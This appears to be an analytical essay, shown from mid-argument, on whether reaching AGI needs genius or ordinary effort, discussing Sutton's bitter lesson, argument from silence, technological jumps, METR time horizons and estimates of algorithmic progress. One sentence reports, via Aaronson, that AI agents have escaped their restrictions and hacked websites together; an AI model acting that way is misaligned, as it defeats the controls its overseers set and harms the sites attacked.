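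Altman and the reader could both be right, since a team may need hundreds of fixes to reach a result first and later discover that two would have been enough. Neither account of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 requires a genius. But Altman didn't expect small wins to be enough for what came next. In the same interview he said that a superintelligence would have to be able to discover new fundamental science, and that OpenAI was still missing ideas for this. He could believe an oracle who told him that a later GPT had become a true AGI with only "very small new ideas", but he would have expected it to need a big new idea.

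Tim Tyler, in *The number of insights before superintelligence*, suggests that machine intelligence may take a few big ideas and many small ones, as powered flight did. Flight began with a few basic principles, and a long engineering project followed. For machine intelligence, the main insights may be that intelligence is a process of learning and that a large network of simple parts can carry it out. Both ideas are old. The rest would be what Tyler calls "a long hard slog", most likely at a large organisation, and he advises people working on the problem in their garages to look into getting hired.

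On this account, genius may have been necessary once but not now. Tyler acknowledges that the problems people have already solved may be systematically easier than those that remain, which would weaken the argument. He also can't rule out a "magic bullet", such as a discovery about how brain cells learn, though he thinks the history of AI gives little support to the idea.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

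Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), published his short essay in March 2019. He argues that for seventy years AI researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs and losing to general methods that used more computation. He names two such methods: search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning from data or experience.

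Many researchers tried to give chess programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs that combined search with learning from self-play overtook programs full of human knowledge. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs that contained facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Neural networks, which rely even less on such facts, later improved on the statistical methods. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes that people had specified, whereas modern networks learn what to look for.

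Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, because it doesn't change much during one project. Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would, and a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. A simpler program then catches up in about seven years without anyone having a new idea, but only if the program with expert knowledge can't make equally good use of the faster machines. Sutton says it often can't, because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less suited to general methods.

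A week later, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose ability had impressed Yudkowsky, replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was still needed and had only moved elsewhere. For example, people designed the front end of image-labelling networks so that the networks recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Leaving a network to learn this for itself would make training far more expensive.

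Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, but it is hard for a network to determine an object's real colour from the pixels in a photograph. Collecting and labelling many more photographs could fix this. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say such a system succeeds without human knowledge, because people supply that knowledge through the labels. People also have to choose the network's structure, plan its training and design special chips to run it.

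He was less successful as a forecaster. He warned that chips were improving more slowly and that training AI was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, which he thought unsustainable. The cost did rise far beyond a university's means, but companies paid it and progress continued.

Brooks shows that ingenuity is still necessary, but not that it has to be rare. Labelling photographs is ordinary work, though designing the first network that could recognise an object anywhere in a picture may have been much harder. Sutton also allows for such ideas when he writes that in speech recognition massive computation became available "and a means was found" to use it well.

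Sutton's examples do show that one kind of brilliance is unnecessary. A person can build a champion chess program without a deep understanding of chess, and such an understanding may even tempt them into the wrong approach. McCarthy's fifty years with logic fit this pattern. But the examples don't show how much ability it takes to invent a general method that keeps improving as computers get faster. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sutton and the co-founder of his new company, Sutton himself says that "you need fancy algorithms", but that they must be able to use more computation.

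### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton doesn't think the bitter lesson is a reason to expect AGI from larger language models, although people often cite it as one. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025, he grants that language models are a way of using massive computation, but says they also put in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake he described in 2019.

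Sutton's main complaint is that a language model doesn't keep learning from experience once it is in use. Patel objected that companies could start with a language model and train it by rewarding good results, as they had already done to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

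Sutton's alternative is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An OaK system would set itself small problems, much as a baby does with a new toy, and build its own concepts by solving them. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said that the core of such a system might fit in about five pages of code. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he admitted that he couldn't show a large working example. OaK depends on reliable continual learning, in which a network learns new things without forgetting old ones or losing its ability to learn. He said that researchers had needed this for forty years and still didn't have it.

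Five pages of code that nobody has managed to write in forty years sounds much more like Yudkowsky's few deep insights than Hanson's thousands of small ones. But Sutton doesn't say that finding those insights will take a genius. In the abstract for an earlier talk, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he says that AI has largely "lost its way" as an industry, and if so, few people have been looking in the right place.

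Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the boom in neural networks and later co-founded OpenAI, also thinks that scaling won't be enough. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another "age of research" from 2026. This implies that ideas will matter more again, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary researchers can have them.

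Sutton told Patel that his lesson was an observation about one seventy-year period and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

### What trial and error needs

Patel cited an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out by reasoning alone how to live in the Arctic by hunting seals. A hunter has to know how to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and each task has many steps. People learned all this over generations by copying their elders and making small changes.

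If Henrich is right, this is better evidence for ordinary effort than anything in Hanson's or Sutton's arguments, because it shows that a group of ordinary people can solve a problem that no individual, however brilliant, could solve by reasoning alone. Natural selection is the extreme case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he worried about what a "mob" of researchers might build. But selection had hundreds of millions of years, and seal hunters had many generations. To work within a few decades, trial and error needs partial credit for partial solutions, fast feedback and a measurable target.

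Partial credit makes the most difference. A combination lock with twenty dials, each with ten digits, has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. If it opens only when every dial is right, a machine that tried a million combinations a second would need about three million years to try them all. But if each dial clicked when it reached the correct digit, a child could open the lock in at most 200 tries.

Without the clicks, extra people hardly help, because ten times as many searchers could handle only one more dial. It would be better to hire someone who can work out most of the combination from theory, and if the theory is hard enough, that person may have to be a genius.

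Researchers working on today's language models get frequent feedback on small improvements. They score a model on how well it predicts text, and a slightly better method usually earns a slightly better score. Altman said on Fridman's podcast that OpenAI could predict a good deal about a fully trained model from a much smaller amount of training, according to Auphonic's transcript. Researchers can therefore try many ideas cheaply before they pay for a large run.

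Small tests also give faster feedback. In a decade, a team can build on its latest result about 3,650 times if each experiment takes a day, but only five times if each takes two years. More staff and computers allow more experiments at once but don't shorten the wait for any of them. When feedback is slow, a project depends more on people who can guess well from very few results.

Quick results can also mislead. Sutton says that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term". A chess team that kept whatever raised this year's score would have kept adding human knowledge and dropped deep search while computers were still too slow for it. Somebody had to persist with a method that was losing at the time. This may take a rare person, but they could be rare for their stubbornness or secure funding rather than genius. Sutton told Patel that he was content to be out of step with his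 field for decades.

Researchers can easily set a measurable target in Go, where a computer can tell who won and can play millions of games. Altman acknowledged that the most important score for a language model is how useful people find it, which is much harder to measure. If researchers use an easier test instead, trial and error will find whatever scores well, whether or not it is useful.

Even a good test may be too noisy to show small improvements. Suppose the score varies by about 5% between identical training runs and a new method improves it by 1%. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each version to be reasonably confident of the difference. That many runs is practical for a small network, but not for a model that costs a hundred million dollars to train.

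Trial and error also requires that people can recover from their errors. Altman said that the only way he knew to solve a problem like AI safety was to keep trying and improving, while limiting the number of situations where people must get it right the first time. A failed attempt to make a model more capable usually wastes only money and time, but people may be unable to recover from a failed attempt to control a very powerful one, as Yudkowsky feared.

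Where these conditions hold, genius is unnecessary, although it may still save time. Continual learning seems to meet them, so it is a test of this claim. A researcher can teach a small network one task, teach it another, and then measure how much of the first it has forgotten, all within a day. If the field has really needed a solution for forty years, the delay may be because few people worked on it, or because methods that helped small networks failed in large ones. Sutton doesn't seem to think the problem itself is especially hard. According to Sequoia Capital, he calls the forgetting "totally curable" with ideas his group already has.

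## Would progress be visible if exceptional people could make it?

Very able people have worked on machine intelligence since the 1950s. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon all worked on it for decades. If people like them could make progress towards AGI, somebody should have noticed it, but for about fifty years there was little to notice. Programs played chess and proved simple theorems, but none looked like an early version of a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work. Perhaps the problem was beyond even the best researchers, or they lacked something other than talent.

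This argument counts against the view that AGI needs exceptional people, but also against the view that ordinary effort is enough. An exceptional researcher can presumably do whatever a competent one can, so if the problem was too hard for the best people, thousands of competent ones would not have helped. Ordinary effort could still be enough, but only if AGI takes hundreds of thousands of person-years. A few dozen people would then have achieved little by 2000, however able they were.

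### The argument in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change someone's mind. Let *p* be the chance, before we look at the record, that exceptional researchers can make progress on AGI. Let *d* be the chance that, if they can, their progress would have shown by now. A long silence can come about in two ways. Either they can make progress and it hasn't shown, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or they can't, which has probability 1 − *p*. After the silence, the chance that they can make progress is

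*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Someone who starts at *p* = 0.5 and thinks that progress would very likely have shown (*d* = 0.8) should end up at about 0.17. With *d* = 0.2 they should end up at about 0.44, so half a century of failure should barely change their mind. The starting point matters as well:

| Chance that progress would have shown (*d*) | Result if *p* = 0.5 | Result if *p* = 0.9 |
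|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The argument is only as strong as *d*, which depends on what kind of problem AGI is. If Hanson is right that it takes thousands of small insights, each should make some system slightly better, and decades of work by very able people should produce visible progress. But no progress may be visible until the last insight is found if Yudkowsky is right that AGI takes a few deep ones. The lack of visible progress is therefore weaker evidence against the few-insights view than against Hanson's. However, if progress wouldn't show, people who hold the few-insights view can't cite any as evidence for it either.

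### Why progress might not have shown

One reason is that few exceptional people may have tried. Yudkowsky's selection effect, if it was real, kept many of them away. As an invented example, suppose each exceptional researcher has a 1% chance a year of making a visible advance when working full time on the problem. Five of them working for twenty years have a 63% chance of at least one advance. If they spend only a tenth of their time on it, the chance falls below 10%. A shortage of attempts can't by itself bring *d* close to zero, since McCarthy and others did spend much of their careers on the problem.

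Another is that partial solutions may not look like progress, as with the combination lock whose dials don't click. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the idea that AGI's precursors could be useless until someone completes them, like half a word processor. Its conclusion is sceptical, because if an ideal AGI would be much more intelligent than a person, then people are working examples of a lesser version, so a mind can be useful without being perfect. I would add animals, which get by with much less intelligence. That makes it hard to believe that every partial success would be worthless, though these minds evolved, and a designed one might be less able to work with flaws or missing parts.

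Secrecy can also hide progress. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, so secrecy hid it for only a few years. An idea that only one or two living people could have had would stay hidden much longer, because nobody else would discover and publish it.

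AI research was fairly open for most of its history, so secrecy explains little of the lack of visible progress before 2010. Secrecy matters more now. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, outsiders cannot see some recent advances, which may be among the more important ones.

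The last reason progress might not be visible is that the hardware needed to demonstrate it may not exist yet. The basic ideas behind neural networks were decades old by 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. A researcher who had today's methods in 1985 could have run them only on tiny networks, and the results might have looked no better than anyone else's.

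*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that AlexNet, which people often remember as the moment when neural networks suddenly started to work, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet contest. But the contest began in 2010, so that trend covered just two years and can't show how much progress the lack of hardware had hidden before then.

Progress would be visible only if someone able tried, the partial result was recognisable, they published it, and computers were good enough to demonstrate it. If each of these has an independent 80% chance, *d* is about 0.41, and a starting probability of 0.5 falls to 0.37. If the chance that computers were good enough was instead 10%, *d* falls to about 0.05, and we can learn almost nothing from the absence of visible progress.

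I think hardware is the best of the four explanations for the years before 2012. But it gives little support to the view that the field lacked talent. If the best people couldn't show progress because their computers were too slow, then computers were the limit in those decades, which is much closer to the fourth hypothesis than to the first.

### How often technology jumps without warning

Examples from other technologies make it easier to judge the idea that progress can stay hidden until the last piece is in place. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing.

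The researchers measured a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken a hundred years, so the machine arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

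Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 32% of the trends had at least one. Such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The trends were chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Even in this sample, a trend averaged about one such jump every thousand years, or roughly a 2% chance in any twenty-year period.

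A sudden jump in a record may still have been foreseeable. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Anyone following aeroplanes could have seen them improve steadily from 1903, but that progress didn't affect the Atlantic record until one of them could fly about 1,600 miles.

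Intercontinental missiles are a purer case. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the trend in rockets could have predicted the jump.

The ten events fall roughly into groups by cause. Four happened mostly because somebody decided to pay for something bigger or longer-range: the pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in 1918. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Two were telegraph cables, which extended an existing land technology across an ocean. Two were the flight and the missile. The last two, nuclear weapons and a new kind of superconductor, depended on new science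 and are the most useful comparisons for AGI.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. After physicists discovered them in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by less than half a degree a year. Theorists took a successful 1957 theory to mean that this temperature could never go much above 30 kelvin, about -240°C. Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller switched from metal alloys to oxides. After three years of work, in 1986, they found an oxide that superconducted at around 30 kelvin, and within a year a related material did so at over 90 kelvin.

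In 1985, an observer could have confidently made the argument from silence about superconductors. Excellent physicists had worked on them for seventy years, progress was slow, and theory seemed to explain why. The observer would have been wrong, mainly because almost everyone had been looking at the wrong materials, not because of secrecy or missing equipment. McCarthy's complaint that AI researchers were working on the wrong problems describes the same kind of mistake. But once two people had shown where to look, others quickly found better materials, so the field had lacked a direction, not people capable of progress.

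Nuclear weapons are harder to interpret. They were thousands of times as powerful as any earlier explosive of the same weight, partly because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. In replies to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader argues that physics wasn't the whole reason for the suddenness, because learning to produce enough uranium and plutonium was part of the progress. Another objects that people can make any historical jump disappear by choosing the right measure and period. Both points are fair, and they also apply to AI, since whether its progress looks sudden or gradual depends a good deal on what one plots.

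Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and averaged two large jumps each. Six tracked something closer to how well a product did its job, and none had a large jump. Six is a small number, but the result fits the idea that people approach what they really want gradually, because they work on it all the time. The two AI trends in the sample, image labelling and chess, had no substantial jumps either. From 1984 to 2018, the rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly that a rating four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out.

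I take this as modest support for a fairly high *d*, provided people are measuring the right thing and the equipment exists. Jumps can surprise experts, as they did with superconductors, but most of the hidden progress in these examples was missed only by people who watched a single record.

### When progress became plain

The argument from silence depends on an absence of visible progress, and progress is now visible. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that about twenty years ago, when people warned of AI taking over the world, he and other computer scientists replied that there would be plenty of warning signs first. Their examples included AI agents escaping their restrictions and hacking websites together, and AI solving famous mathematical problems. Aaronson says these things have now happened, and he objects to people who respond by naming some new feat that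 would impress them instead.

METR's time horizons give a more systematic record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and usually at a larger share of shorter ones.

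The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by about ten each year. From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled about every seven months, or grown a little over threefold each year, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

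The growth has surprised people who measure it professionally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. The researcher no longer thought it plausible that, after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. The 27-hour figure appeared within those ten months.

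The exact horizons are uncertain. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested.

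The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

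That second number is a useful check on claims that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, *Welcome to the AGI era*, 2026). A model that matches professionals on a fifth of freelance projects doesn't yet meet that definition. But going from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is clearly progress of some kind.

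It follows that people can make progress, at least on whatever these tests measure. This doesn't show whether the people who made it were exceptional. The problem could still be beyond any living researcher, but only if current methods improve for a while and then stop short of AGI.

### Whether the gains count towards generality

Some sceptics accept that scores have risen but deny that this shows progress towards AGI. Chess programs improved for decades without becoming able to do anything else, so a rising score may show only that a system is getting better at one kind of task. If today's gains are of that sort, there has still been no visible progress towards AGI, and the argument based on that absence still applies.

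Suppose real progress towards generality had a 90% chance of producing the gains we see, and companies' training on particular kinds of task had a 30% chance of producing the same gains without such progress. By Bayes' rule, someone who began at even odds should then be 75% confident that the progress is real. If the second chance were 80%, their confidence should be only 53%. High scores on tests that companies can train for are therefore weak evidence. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The freelance projects are better evidence because they vary widely and an agent has to produce work a client would accept.

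One way to look for gaps in models' generality is to ask them easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

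This is a weakness, though I don't think it shows a lack of generality. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, so a small error rate would explain most of the drop. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often models fail at easy tasks. But small error rates matter in long jobs. If a job has fifty steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, 97% reliability at each step gives only a 22% chance of finishing without an error, while 99.9% gives 95%.

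Everyday work inside AI companies is a harder test for the optimists. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The extrapolation had the best models in September 2026 completing 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam says the gap is growing.

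Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation and from demanding 80% success, but the gap is still large at a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks its staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The best public models in METR's tests succeed half the time on tasks about ten times as long. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, and real tasks often come with vague instructions that a benchmark's designers would have clarified. But people have to deal with vague instructions too in most intellectual work.

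Judgement seems to be the models' main weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because companies can easily train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but not on tasks where success is hard to define or takes years to confirm. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Progress in judgement is therefore visible, though slower and less certain than in coding.

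Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a broader objection to all such measurements. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, but a rise of one point on an AI benchmark can mean a large improvement or almost none. Scores can rank models, but they don't measure how much better one is than another. If Lewis is right, nobody can tell from a benchmark whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. The argument about visibility survives this objection because it depends only on the ranking. Progress would be visible if later models were better than earlier ones at work that requires generality.

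### What would settle it

A good test would look at a system's weakest abilities, for example by scoring it on each of Burnell and colleagues' ten mental faculties. A system at the 99th percentile on nine of them and the 20th on the tenth has an average of about 91, but it would fail at any job that depends on the tenth. Progress towards generality would show up as a year-to-year rise in the lowest score, on tasks that nobody trained the system for. A rise in the average alone would give the sceptics some support.

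Another test would measure learning on the job, which Sutton considers the main thing language models lack. Researchers could give a system and several newly hired people the same unfamiliar job, then compare their work after a day, a month and six months. The people would improve as they learned how the organisation worked, so a system that started ahead but never improved would eventually fall behind. If a system kept pace with the new hires in several quite different jobs, it would be hard to argue that it was good only at the kinds of task it had trained on.

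Companies could also publish comparable figures for everyday work every few months, as OpenAI has begun to do in *Research acceleration* (2026). The gap between benchmarks and everyday work should narrow as models improve if the gains are general, but stay wide or grow, as Naam believes it is doing now, if they come mostly from training on checkable tasks. One or two years of such figures from several companies would be much more informative than another perfect score on a puzzle test.

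Both sides would have to say beforehand which results would change their minds. Otherwise sceptics can keep asking for a new feat, as Aaronson complains, and optimists can keep announcing AGI whenever a model does well on a new test.

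## What produced the advances so far

Recent models are better than older ones because companies trained them with more computing power, better data and better methods. Money can buy the computers and often the data, so how much of the progress could be due to genius depends on how much each of the three contributed.

Researchers usually divide the credit using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a training run uses *T* operations, and each does the work of *A* operations under an older method, effective compute is *T* × *A*. A method that halves the operations needed for a given result doubles *A*, which has the same effect as doubling the number of machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of tests.

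Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, making effective compute grow 15-fold. In powers of ten, compute contributes 0.70 and efficiency 0.48, for a total of 1.18. Compute therefore accounts for 59% of the growth and efficiency for 41%. These are shares of logarithmic growth, not of the final result. With no new methods, a company would have ended the year with a third as much effective compute.

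Researchers can't observe *A* directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement that training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity from the growth that labour and capital don't explain. *A* therefore includes better data as well as better algorithms, along with any measurement errors.

### An early estimate

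Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early estimate of how quickly methods have improved, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicts standard samples of text. They fitted an equation that relates a model's error to its number of parameters, amount of training data and date. If a 2020 model makes smaller errors than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters and amount of data, they attribute the difference to better methods. On average, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months.

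From 2014 to 2023, better methods made training an estimated 22,000 times as efficient. Training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Measured in powers of ten, training compute contributed 6 of the 10.3, or 58% of the growth. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor lowered the error, averaged over the possible orders of adding the factors. By this method, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement. They estimated that the transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, which in powers of ten is about a fifth of the gains from better methods.

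The eight-month figure is very uncertain. In the published conference version, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, so efficiency could be growing anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. No pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain. The equation also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho later conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this last assumption was clearly false. One critic estimated that it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

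### A few changes that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out which ideas produced the gains. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes combined produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

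That is nowhere near 22,000. Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. Before the transformer, most leading language models were LSTMs, a kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew as both got more compute. When the researchers extended the trend to the much larger training runs of 2023, they got this breakdown:

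| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to an early kind of transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could be due to better data, smaller innovations that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

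If this is right, a steady annual rate of algorithmic progress may not reflect a steady supply of ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that keeps the same modern design and trains it with more compute every year. Its efficiency seems to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the older design falls further behind as compute increases, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. So one idea from 2017 can keep adding to measured algorithmic progress for years, as long as developers keep increasing the compute they train with.

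But the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the trend has to hold over a further 100,000-fold increase. A small error in its slope would change the figure a lot. The study also stops at 2023. One critic, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many later methods from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that the study didn't test, such as more compact ways of storing a model's working memory. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose author disclaims expertise, reaches a similar conclusion to the study from the literature. It attributes the gains to the transformer, plus perhaps another tenfold improvement from all changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018.

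### Better data since 2019

Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, and Dwarkesh Patel ran experiments on data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Han and Patel, 2026) covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly known recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They used combinations of the two to train small models, then gave the models ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

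At the largest budget tested, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 text started from a much larger share of the web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

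These gains overlap. Han and Patel measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the gains multiplied, the newest recipe and the newest text together would be worth 44 times as much compute. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, some 50 million times fewer than Grok 4's. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. They also think the main value of better recipes, which an experiment with small models can't measure, was to make huge training runs possible, because older designs tend to become unstable or run out of memory.

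This result and the finding that the transformer accounts for most of the progress can both be right, because the oldest recipe Han and Patel used, GPT-2's, was already a transformer. They fit together if the transformer made an enormous difference before 2019 and work on data contributed more than further design changes afterwards. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued from experience in the field that better data "utterly dwarfed" most recent algorithmic improvements.

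Work on data looks a lot like ordinary research effort. Researchers can filter a collection in several ways, train a small model on each version and keep whichever does best. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says the gains came mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. People who know machine learning can do this without being experts in anything else. Companies also buy a good deal of data. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue.

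Newer estimates of the overall rate haven't narrowed the range. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that efficiency was growing about tenfold a year, counting the training that follows pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources agree on halving times of six to eight months, but one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests but had too little data to check whether gains depend on scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still found that estimates differ by a factor of ten.

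Computing power seems to be the largest single contributor in most accounts, though this is uncertain. That fits the view that computers are the main limit, while the work on data fits the view that ordinary effort is enough. If any of this required genius, it was most likely in the few ideas that made large training runs worthwhile, above all the transformer.

### Why a large gain needn't come from a genius

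The value of an idea depends on what other people do with it. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a modern transformer would have been about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 training budgets. The advantage is several times larger at recent budgets, although the basic idea is the same. That increase comes from companies spending more money, so it is not evidence of how clever anyone was in 2017.

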